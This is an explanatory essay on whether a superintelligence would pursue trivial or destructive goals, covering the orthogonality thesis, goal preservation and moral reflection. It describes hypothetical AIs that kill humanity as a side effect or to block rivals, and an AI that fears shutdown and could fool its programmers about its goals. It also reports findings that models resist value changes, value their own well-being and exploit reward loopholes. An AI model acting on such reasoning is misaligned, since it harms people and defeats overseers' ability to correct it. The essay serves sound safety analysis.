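# Would a Superintelligence Have Anything Better to Do? Trivial Goals, Destructive Acts and the Long-Run Future

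## What the question asks

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such a mind would far outdo the best human brains. The paper excludes IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, because it was good only at chess.

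Writers who worry about superintelligence often describe it doing things that sound beneath it, such as turning the Earth into paperclips (the best-known story), running errands for people, or killing everyone. Many readers find this hard to believe because they expect a mind so far above ours to have better things to do. Their doubt is reasonable, but it combines several claims that need separate answers.

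### How people voice the doubt

After a public debate on AI, the economist Joshua Gans asked in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* why a superintelligent machine would bother to kill everyone. He reasoned that it wouldn't be easy, that people would pose little threat to the machine unless it went to war with them, and that it would gain little because there is so much to use elsewhere in the universe.

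The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the case humorously in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on Idle Words. He recalled a robot from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs when it learns that its purpose is to pass the butter. He guessed that a machine built to make paperclips would be more likely to write poems about them than to destroy the universe. He also described his old roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

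These are different doubts. Gans imagines a machine that has goals and calculates that killing people isn't worth the resources. The butter robot understands its job but finds it unworthy. The roommate isn't ambitious, and nothing suggests that he had found a more worthwhile purpose.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem explored this idea at length in *Golem XIV* (1981), a book presented as the lectures of a supercomputer. In the invented history that opens it, the Pentagon builds a series of machines to plan its wars. The builders put obedience into the machines' structure, at the level where humans have their basic urges, rather than teaching them ethics as people learn it, but this fails. Golem XIV tells a meeting of military experts that it has no interest in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine or in America's place in the world, and it doesn't change its position when threatened with dismantling.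 Another machine, Honest Annie, stops answering anybody. A third declares that geopolitical problems are nothing next to ontological ones, meaning questions about what exists, and the narrator concludes that the United States has spent $276 billion on a set of philosophers.

Lem's narrator also concludes that humanity need not fear a takeover, because Golem doesn't care about power. The book makes such a machine easy to imagine, but it is little evidence of how likely one is, because Lem chose what Golem would care about. He gave it one trait in common with people, an intense intellectual curiosity, which makes philosophy a better use of its time than war. Without that curiosity, Golem would have no more reason to give lectures than to plan missile strikes. In a comment on Lem.pl, Lem said that writing the lecture had convinced him that a brain can exist apart from a personality. If he was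 right, the story is less reassuring, because a great intellect without a human character might also lack the human feeling that some jobs are beneath it.

### Goals, errands and paperclips

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) uses the terms this way and treats skill at picking good instrumental goals as a hallmark of intelligence.

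A superintelligence may do a task only as a means to its final goal. Häggström discusses a machine whose only final goal is to win at the board game Go, an example he takes from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. The machine might decide to rob a bank so that it can bribe its human opponent. It has no interest in robbery itself, and would do something far duller if that were the surest way to win its next game. So we can infer little about a superintelligence's final goal from seeing it do a tedious task.

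The standard example of a strange final goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. In Bostrom's early version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips stand in for any product that seems pointless to us. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds an agent that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Someone who uses the word to mean wisdom about what to want will disagree with him from the start.

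### Four senses of "better"

"I have better things to do" can mean at least four things. The other activity may serve the speaker's goals better, be more interesting, be more valuable regardless of what the speaker wants, or have a larger effect on the world.

People rarely need to separate these, partly because human motives are so mixed. Bostrom observes that we have competing drives that shift with our state, and often no top goal that anyone could identify. Interest, ambition and a sense of what matters all influence the same person, frequently in the same direction. An artificial agent may have much simpler motives.

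Müller and Cannon ask why the Go machine would never arrive at the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström answers that it depends on what "utility" refers to. If it refers to the machine's own goal, and the number of Go wins stays the same, then killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero, and the machine would be mistaken to believe otherwise. But one could also define utility without reference to the machine's goal, for example as pleasure minus suffering summed over all sentient beings. The thought may well be true on that definition, and a superintelligence could presumably work that out. It could hold both views without contradicting itself because they use different definitions of utility.

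The example of a pi calculator shows how all four senses differ. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence whose only final goal is to compute more digits of pi for ever. Pi has no last digit, so the work never runs out.

If a system's final goal is to compute digits of pi, then by its own goals it has nothing better to do. Whether the digits interest it is a separate question. It may have nothing that deserves to be called interest, or it may be curious, find the theory of prime numbers far more absorbing than the next trillion digits, and go on computing digits anyway. A system could also find pi fascinating but have curing malaria as its final goal. Computing digits would then be the most interesting thing it could do, but a waste of time as measured by its goal.

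The value of the digits of pi is easier to judge. IFLScience's *Why NASA only uses a handful of the 628 trillion known digits* reproduces an explanation by Marc Rayman of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who says that 37 decimal places would give the circumference of a circle as large as the visible universe to within the width of a hydrogen atom. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) describes a calculation of 314 trillion digits that took a single server nearly 110 days, an average of about 33 million digits a second. The calculation set a record and may have other small benefits, but only an unusual theory of value would make an eternity of this the best thing a mind could do.

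The size of the effect depends on how the system does the job. A single server running for a century changes almost nothing. But more computers produce more digits, so the system may better achieve its goals by covering the continents with computers. That would have an enormous effect and be a catastrophe for everyone living there, but it would be no more interesting than running the single server, since the digits are the same.

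### The doubt as an argument

Set out in steps, the doubt looks like this:

1. A superintelligence would see which activities are worthwhile.
2. Ordinary tasks and destructive ones are not among them.
3. It would act on what it sees.

So it would do neither.

The conclusion follows as long as "worthwhile" means the same thing throughout the argument, but it is hard to find a single meaning that makes every premise seem plausible.

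If "worthwhile" means worthwhile by the system's own goals, it's easy to grant that a superintelligence would see what is worthwhile and act on it, because that is more or less what Bostrom means by intelligence. But then the claim that ordinary and destructive tasks aren't worthwhile is a guess about which goals the system has. The guess is wrong for the paperclip maximizer, because by its goals making paperclips is the most worthwhile thing to do, and turning the Earth into factories is a good way to make them.

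Most people who voice the doubt probably mean worthwhile in fact. This reading makes it much more plausible that paperclips and slaughter don't qualify, but it gives less support to the claim about ordinary tasks, since few people think curing a disease or feeding someone is worthless. The bigger difficulties are whether there are facts about value for the system to find, and whether finding them would change what it does. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better at ethics than we are, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. He doesn't think good conduct would follow automatically, because he also thinks a superintelligence could have paperclips as its sole goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) takes the same view. It denies that a highly intelligent system would have to realize that paperclips or decimals of pi are a dumb thing to pursue and turn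 to art or human happiness. This denial relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The most serious disagreement is about this thesis, which some philosophers reject.

If "worthwhile" means interesting, the argument rests on a claim about psychology. A system that got bored as people do might well avoid errands. But we would need a reason to think that it has interests, and another to think that they would override its goal when the two conflicted. Cegłowski's example of a poem-writing paperclip machine assumes both. The Idle Words talk offers a general reason, that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. That may be true, but those motivations could include a wish to do one's job, or to do something much worse than make paperclips.

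If "worthwhile" means large in effect, a superintelligence that pursued only worthwhile goals would presumably not fetch the butter, because that is a small matter. But the argument would give it no reason to avoid dismantling a planet. This is an odd result, because destruction is what worries people.

### Destruction as an aim and as a side effect

The word "destructive" also needs care. People sometimes destroy a thing because they want it gone, and sometimes because it is in the way of something else they're doing.

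A superintelligence might aim at human deaths, either for their own sake, which few writers treat as the main worry, or as a means to something else. The forum essay *But why would the AI kill us* gives a reason of the second kind: people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Removing the people early might be easier than preparing for whatever they build next. Gans's doubt fits this case well, because if killing is a project, it makes sense to ask what it would require and what it would achieve. A defender of the three-step argument has to show here that a superintelligence wouldn't have human deaths as a final goal, and that killing would be a poor way to reach its other goals.

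Most versions of the paperclip story involve no such project. The maximizer uses the planet to make paperclips, and people die because they live on it. *But why would the AI kill us* treats this as sufficient reason for an AI to kill us, provided that its goals have nothing to do with ours and that more resources would serve them better. The essay also considers the objection that humans don't kill all the cows. It replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, a decline that hardly any car buyers intended.

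In this case, showing that killing people isn't worthwhile doesn't help, because the system could cause their deaths without ever thinking that killing them was worthwhile. Gans could be right that a superintelligence has better things to do than fight us, and people could still die as a side effect of those things. Defending the argument would require showing either that the system would give something up to keep people alive, or that its work would never use up what they need. An indifferent system, meaning one whose final goals give no weight to humans for or against, would give something up only if keeping people alive served some other goal it had.

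## Whether high intelligence rules out trivial goals

Someone who thinks that a superintelligence would never devote itself to computing pi may mean that no such mind could exist, that one could exist but would be very hard to build, or only that nobody is likely to end up with one, given how people actually make AI systems. Writers on both sides often shift between these claims, and most of the well-known arguments are about whether such a mind could exist.

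### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He says "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

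His main argument is that intelligence, in his narrow sense, can serve any goal. A system that searches for the plan that would produce the most paperclips must be able to identify paperclips, but the search works whether or not paperclips are worth having.

Bostrom also tries to weaken the intuition that an intelligent mind would want sensible things. Our sense of how much minds can differ comes from meeting people. The minds of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. We could guess that even an intelligent alien would care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

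One objection is that a superintelligence would find out what is worth doing, and that knowing this would move it to act. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, calls this the motivating belief objection. The philosopher David Hume held that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. On his view, an AI that computes digits of pi could believe that curing malaria is better and still carry on computing, unless it already wanted to do what is better.

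If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, the objection fails, but some moral theorists think he was wrong. Bostrom therefore describes three ways his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override the motivating beliefs. It might never form those beliefs, however intelligent it is. Or engineers might build a system so alien that it plans well without having anything that corresponds to a belief or a desire.

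Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could fail to form such an important belief because intelligence, as he uses the word, is less than full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered the man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. A superintelligence might likewise lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts fully and still be just as good at getting what it wants.

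Someone who wants a richer notion of intelligence could refuse to call a paperclip maximizer intelligent, but that choice of word wouldn't determine whether the machine could outplan us.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Recent papers repeat the thesis in similar terms. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes intelligence and final goals as logically independent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the modest conclusion that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. "Orthogonal" can also suggest that intelligence and final goals are uncorrelated, a much stronger claim that Bostrom's arguments don't support.

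### From possible agents to ones we could build

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to extend the thesis from logically possible agents to machines that people could build. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and others would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He excludes both kinds and defends the thesis for the remaining goals, which clearly include computing pi.

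Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it receives. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody could run it, but Armstrong imagines an agent with similarly impossible resources and some goal G, whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G. If the designer would succeed, then such a machine can exist. Anyone who denies that such a machine can exist has to say that the designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and huge resources. The argument shows how much a denial commits us to, but it isn't an independent proof, since the designer would fail if no such machine were possible.

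For machines of roughly human ability, Armstrong appeals to the range of things people do. Most people would work hard at nearly any task if a gunman threatened them, and the threat wouldn't make them less intelligent. He suggests combining the threatened worker and the gunman into a single system, which would then pursue whatever the gunman could measure. The gunman wouldn't need to be clever, only able to check, for example, whether the worker was producing the digits of pi.

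Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Suppose we connect an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to produce digits of pi. The AI asks the oracle which of its possible actions would produce the most digits, then takes that action. Together they pursue this goal with superhuman planning skill, even though the oracle doesn't share it. Anyone who rejects the argument has to hold that nobody could build an oracle or use one this way. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents we could build, not to have proved it.

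Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, defends a stronger version. It holds that a strange goal makes an agent no harder to design, except to the extent that it is hard to work out how to achieve the goal. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions and could answer them the same way. It would do science even without being curious, because it could see as well as we can that physics leads to better paperclip factories.

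Arbital distinguishes a brilliant mind that wants paperclips from a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5, although one could argue for either from the sheer number of possible minds. The difference, Arbital argues, is that we can explain how a paperclip maximizer could be as good at science as anyone else, but we have no such explanation for a mind with false arithmetic.

Commenters on the entry are less confident. One points out that a vast space of possibilities can still have rules, since there are infinitely many integers and none has two different prime factorizations. Another, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, says that 99% confidence is "clearly crazy" if the thesis means that every goal is compatible with the highest possible efficiency. An agent might have to spend effort stopping its internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, which would give an advantage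 to a system whose only goal was to spread. He still thinks a looser version of the thesis is very likely, in which an agent with a strange goal need only be half as efficient. If some goals turn out to be unworkable, he thinks human values are more likely to be among them than paperclips, so his doubts give little support to the hope that intelligence brings good goals with it.

### Goertzel's reply: who cares about "in principle"?

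In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (spring 2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel argued about what is likely rather than what is possible. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI, and Goertzel chaired the AI company Novamente. Muehlhauser asked Goertzel which parts of Bostrom's paper had not persuaded him.

Goertzel said that the orthogonality thesis might well be true, but he didn't think possibility "in principle" mattered. He doubted that any level of intelligence was likely to go with any goal in practice. He instead proposed the interdependency thesis, according to which different levels of intelligence will, in the actual world, correlate strongly with different probability distributions over final goals. He thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to have a goal as stupid as tiling the cosmos with Mickey Mice.

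Goertzel objected especially to Bostrom's remark that a superintelligence that valued only digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Bostrom had given no evidence for this, and Goertzel suspected the reverse. Calculating pi is simple and may not need a superintelligence, so it might be a very unlikely goal for one. If somebody built such a machine and connected it to the real world, Goertzel expected something to subvert its goal and leave it with a "less idiotic" one.

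Muehlhauser couldn't see why an intelligent system would decide that its goal was stupid and change it, since it would have reason to keep the goal it had. (Whether reflection could change a goal is a large, separate question.) He suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", which is roughly an agent's ability to shape the world to its preferences, across a very broad range of possible preferences and environments. A machine with enormous optimization power and the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, will simply be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary.

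Goertzel called it narrow-minded to describe a superhuman mind as an optimization power. He thought this was a bit like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is true but leaves out most of what people do. He wasn't confident that we could usefully describe such a mind as optimizing anything.

Talking about optimization power avoids suggesting that a superintelligence must be wise. But optimization power is ability measured across many different preferences, so the concept assumes that the ability can be separated from the preferences, which Goertzel doubted. Muehlhauser also said that a superhuman machine would "almost certainly" optimize for something people don't want, because what people want is complex and fragile. That claim about likelihood needs evidence about how developers would give a machine its goals, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't provide.

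The dog analogy also weakens Goertzel's own argument. If we understand superhuman minds as poorly as dogs understand us, we can't be confident that they would find computing pi idiotic. He also doesn't explain what would subvert the goal. Builders who try to give a machine the goal of computing pi may well fail, but Armstrong asks why failed attempts should lead to a narrower range of goals instead of a wider one. The machine might end up caring only about the electrical signal that used to mean "correct digit", which would be just as idiotic a goal.

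Another objection to the pi example came from a commenter on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue, who noted that people with no built-in interest in pi happily spend their lives on it. They look for patterns in the digits, prove theorems, invent faster algorithms and build supercomputers to run them. A second reader called this a straw man, since Goertzel had never mentioned boredom. The commenter did answer one of Goertzel's points, though. A program for pi is easy to write, but getting ever more digits is an engineering problem that could occupy a mind of any size. Still, the example doesn't make a superintelligent pi calculator likely, because people who love pi also love other things, and most of them would stop computing in an emergency.

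Goertzel ended by admitting that his own view also rested on intuition. He felt strongly that OpenCog, his AI project, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could only argue that it might. He had shown that Bostrom gave no argument that a superintelligent pi calculator would be easy to build, but he gave little reason to think one was unlikely.

How easy it would be to give a machine a trivial goal depends on the method. A rule that scores a machine by how many correct digits of pi it produces takes a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for human welfare. If programmers wrote goals directly into machines, Bostrom would probably be right that trivial goals are easier to build in. Developers of language models instead train a system on examples and feedback, and the score they use in training needn't become the system's goal. A developer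 who starts from a model of human writing may find it easier to produce a helpful conversationalist than a system whose only goal is to calculate pi.

### Whether intelligence needs values to work

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives a reason, missing from Goertzel's thesis, why intelligence and values would go together. He calls their separation highly unrealistic because they evolved together in living things. A bitter taste, for example, is both a judgment that a berry is bad and, in effect, a prediction that it will make the animal ill. Values also direct the animal's attention to the few things that matter and let it ignore the rest.

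Heylighen argues that any intelligence needs such a filter because it cannot check every sequence of events that might be relevant, a difficulty known as the frame problem. In chess, about 30 possible moves a turn for about 60 turns gives some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Language models get around this by learning from human text which continuations are plausible, and he says that they absorb human values in doing so. An agent that judged everything by its contribution to paperclips would lack this guidance. It would have to consider every possible obstacle, including termites, rust and sunspots, and could never finish.

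The chess example counts against his argument. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, with winning as their only objective. They use rough estimates of which positions look good and ignore most of the rest, so they don't have to examine 10⁸⁸ games. A mind does need a filter, but the filter can serve a single, trivial goal. A paperclip maximizer could learn, as any factory manager does, that rust matters and sunspots mostly don't, and it could make a great many paperclips without a complete list of obstacles.

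Heylighen reasonably answers that chess is a closed world whose shortcuts don't carry over to problems in general. A machine that is good at everything has to learn what matters from somewhere, and human writing is the richest source available, so the first very capable systems will plausibly know human values thoroughly. But a system could use that knowledge without sharing the values, as a con man does when he works out what his victim holds dear. Heylighen also claims that a single overriding goal would make an agent much less capable. If that is true, Arbital's strong version is false. He bases the claim on the frame problem and reports no experiment comparing agents with and without such a goal.

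Heylighen's most striking claim is that a language model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production has zero probability of proposing to use human flesh. "Very low" would be easier to defend, because language models choose words by probability, and something they have rarely seen is improbable rather than impossible. Heylighen notes that a model may have read commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. He also assumes that public texts seldom contain plans for murder or theft, which overlooks a good deal of crime fiction and history. Elsewhere he says that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss, and that developers need guardrails against this. They wouldn't need them if training on human text reliably kept models from proposing harmful means.

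Even if Heylighen were right about harmful means, his argument would not rule out trivial goals. He says that language models have no goals of their own and take them from their users. A user can ask for digits of pi or a plan for counting the sand on Boracay, and neither request conflicts with ordinary human values. A system that applies the same ability to whatever task it receives looks more like support for the orthogonality thesis than a counterexample.

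### Goals learned from human writing

Training on human text probably does make human-like motives more likely. Bostrom compares Arendt with Benny Hill to warn against expecting human motives from a mind picked arbitrarily from all possible minds, but developers don't pick minds that way. He also says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives. A model trained on human writing isn't such a copy, but it starts out much more like us than an arbitrary mind would. Its developers also have purposes, and Armstrong expects real teams to aim for a narrow range of possible goals. For them, he says, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't supply good goals if they fail to.

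The range of human goals is still wide. Armstrong mentions saints, serial killers, foot fetishists and instinctive accountants. All of them have left traces in writing, as have people who collect bottle tops or try to break the record for pi. A model that predicts text well has to represent all these motives, including ones its developers would hate it to have. Later training, in which developers reward some responses over others, strongly affects which of these motives, if any, guide the model's own behavior. Heylighen acknowledges that systems trained on rewards sometimes exploit loopholes to maximize the score without doing what the designer intended. Such training could therefore give a model a trivial goal even when the text it learned from would lead it toward other goals.

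*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, summarizes research in which larger language models had more coherent preferences than smaller ones, though not always the ones developers intended. In some contexts the models valued their own well-being above that of humans. They valued human lives differently depending on where people lived, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. The paper also cites an early evaluation by Takemoto, who found that models mostly shared the human preference for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 deviated notably.

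These findings fit a modest form of the interdependency thesis. The preferences resemble things people care about, including some they are ashamed of, and none resembles a desire to make paperclips for their own sake. On this evidence, it would be surprising if training that began with human text produced a superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate pi. But the evidence comes from systems well short of superintelligence, and it supports a link between goals and training data more than one between goals and intelligence. A superintelligence that learned mainly by trial and error on measurable tasks, or that earlier AI systems had designed, might be shaped much less by human writing, and its goals would then be harder to predict.

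## Whether it would give up its goal on reflection

A superintelligence that started with a trivial goal might not keep it. People sometimes look back at what they have spent years on, decide it was a waste, and do something else. A much better reasoner could presumably examine its goals at least as well as we can. Many people may have this in mind when they say a superintelligence would find better things to do.

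### Why general intelligence might be enough

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives the most careful version of this argument. The usual case for worrying about superintelligence combines two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. If so, the two claims don't combine into a valid argument.

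Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent system could think about its ends as well as its means. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They add that the frightening stories about AI rely on the same ability to think beyond the immediate task. A chess computer becomes dangerous only when it looks beyond the board and considers its electricity supply, or the people who might switch it off. They question why a system that can do this would not also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

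They consider four possible answers and think that all of them sit badly with the fact that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström replies to each:

- **It can't reflect on its goals.** Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition can do any kind of thinking that people can.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** He expects it to think about its instrumental goals all the time. How often it would reconsider its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
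- **It reflects but never revises its goals.** He thinks this is nearly right. It could change its final goal but would rarely or never do so, except in some special dealings with other agents.
- **It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because an AI's goal is just whatever it acts to achieve.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the machine would revise its goal. Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary to suppose that a Go-playing machine could come up with the idea of robbing a bank but not with the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that being able to consider an idea doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would keep it from believing so. By the machine's own standard of winning at Go, keeping a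 promise has no value in itself, so the machine would be right to reject the idea that keeping one is better than breaking it.

The line also looks less arbitrary once we ask why the machine steps back. The chess computer thinks about electricity because losing power would stop it from winning. Müller and Cannon compare general intelligence to an army general who decides to lose a battle in order to win the war, but their general gives up only a means to a goal he still has. The adult who lets the child win is a better example for them, though that adult presumably cared about the child before the game began.

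### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström expects so little revision because of goal preservation, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its final goal. He imagines a paperclip maximizer prompted to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It predicts that a superintelligence will make more paperclips by continuing to pursue them than by switching to protecting forests, so it keeps its goal.

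The maximizer could understand ecosystems and still reach this result. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung allows that a superintelligence might be the best at writing ethics papers and answering questions about what it ought to do. It would still have no motive to change its goal to fit the answers. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares the superintelligence to a football player who wants his team to win. The player has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might then join the other side.

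The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then do that". He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of the paperclip kind, which is part of what his opponents deny.

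People seem to change their final goals, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to behave differently should explain why. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Häggström suggests that we often don't know what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out one after another until something suits us. A paperclip maximizer would know exactly what its final goal was. The closest human comparison Häggström can find is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next shot.

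Häggström's explanation is more convincing, but it limits how far his argument applies. A system whose training left it with mixed and unclear motives would be more like us than like the paperclip maximizer. Its goals might well change as it worked out what it cared about, and goal preservation does little to help us predict what they would become.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can abandon its goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has. While it has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to pursue it, and once the goal is gone, it has no reason to pursue it. This may well show that rationality permits an agent to drop a goal, but it gives the paperclip maximizer no reason to do so. That machine picks whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips, including when it considers rewriting its own goal. An agent that cares only about the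 present moment is different, because what it will want tomorrow makes no difference to anything it wants now.

### When changing goals would pay

Goal preservation has exceptions, and Bostrom describes several cases in which an agent can best serve its present goal by giving it up. An agent might make itself care about keeping its word so that others will make deals with it, or adopt a goal because someone else wants it to. It might drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part would use more resources than it is likely to be worth. It might also change its goals because it already wanted to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

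Häggström gives a more dramatic case. An even more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and reads its goal from its source code. It orders the maximizer to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If the maximizer refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that an agent using functional decision theory, a controversial approach designed partly to resist blackmail, apparently wouldn't give in.)

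The maximizer changes its goal here without being persuaded that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. If the kidnapper had wanted to cover the Earth in thumbtacks, the same reasoning would have led the maximizer to help.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) work out when this kind of change makes sense. They describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. An agent with utility function U₁ should switch to U₂ only if it expects switching to score higher on U₁ than not switching. This will mostly happen when the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see its utility function.

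In their opening story, a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it adds human flourishing, then makes its code easier to read so that the programmers can check that its goals have changed. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

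The story ends hopefully only if the programmers can turn the machine off and can tell whether it has really changed, and they may not be able to do either. The machine would have served its original goal even better by keeping that goal and fooling them. Miller and colleagues accept that an agent far more powerful than everyone around it needn't worry about how others treat it, and they say the orthogonality thesis applies in full in that situation.

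Bargaining can also leave an agent with a goal it would originally have rejected. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful AI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it accepted both changes willingly. At the first change, it could have ruled out any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But stronger protection for that goal would have made its ally trust it less.

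### Whether it would discover that its goal is worthless

Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have better things to do probably expects it to give up its goal because it sees the truth, rather than because someone bargains with it. This requires that there are moral truths a superintelligence would find, and that finding them would move it to act.

Häggström gives the name Moral Realism Tall Order to three assumptions: some morality is objectively true, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and knowing it compels the agent to follow it. He accepts that most of his case for goal preservation fails if all three hold. He is skeptical of the Tall Order, but he doesn't think anyone should give it a probability of zero.

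The forum essay *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* defends the realist side. It starts from Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. A fully rational person would see that the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is. In the same way, the essay argues, a mind vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. To take over the world, such a mind would have to understand calculus and other abstract truths, and the author thinks it would be strange if it could grasp those but no moral ones. The author puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50%, but still gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

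If there are moral truths to find, a superintelligence would plausibly be good at moral reasoning. But the comparison with calculus overlooks motivation. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to correct its mistakes in calculus, because they would lead it to build worse factories. It may have no such reason to correct its moral mistakes, since these may not reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

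*The domain of orthogonality*, another forum post, gives a reason why moral ignorance might be a disadvantage after all. People would try very hard to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict what they would do. If moral truths guide human behavior, the machine would have to learn those truths to predict people well, and if the truths motivate anyone who grasps them, it could not then go through with its plan. The post acknowledges that this protection would fail if people noticed the plan too late, or if the machine were so powerful that nothing they did could affect it. It might also fail if the machine learned about morality only implicitly.

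A simpler problem is that to predict people, a machine has to know what they believe about morality, but not whether they are right. An atheist who knows the religious calendar can predict when her neighbors will fast. A machine could likewise learn that most people will risk their lives for their children without concluding that they ought to.

### Whether moral knowledge would move it

Philosophers disagree about whether finding the moral truth would give the machine any motive to act on it. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. Moral externalists think the motive has to come from something else, such as a desire to be good.

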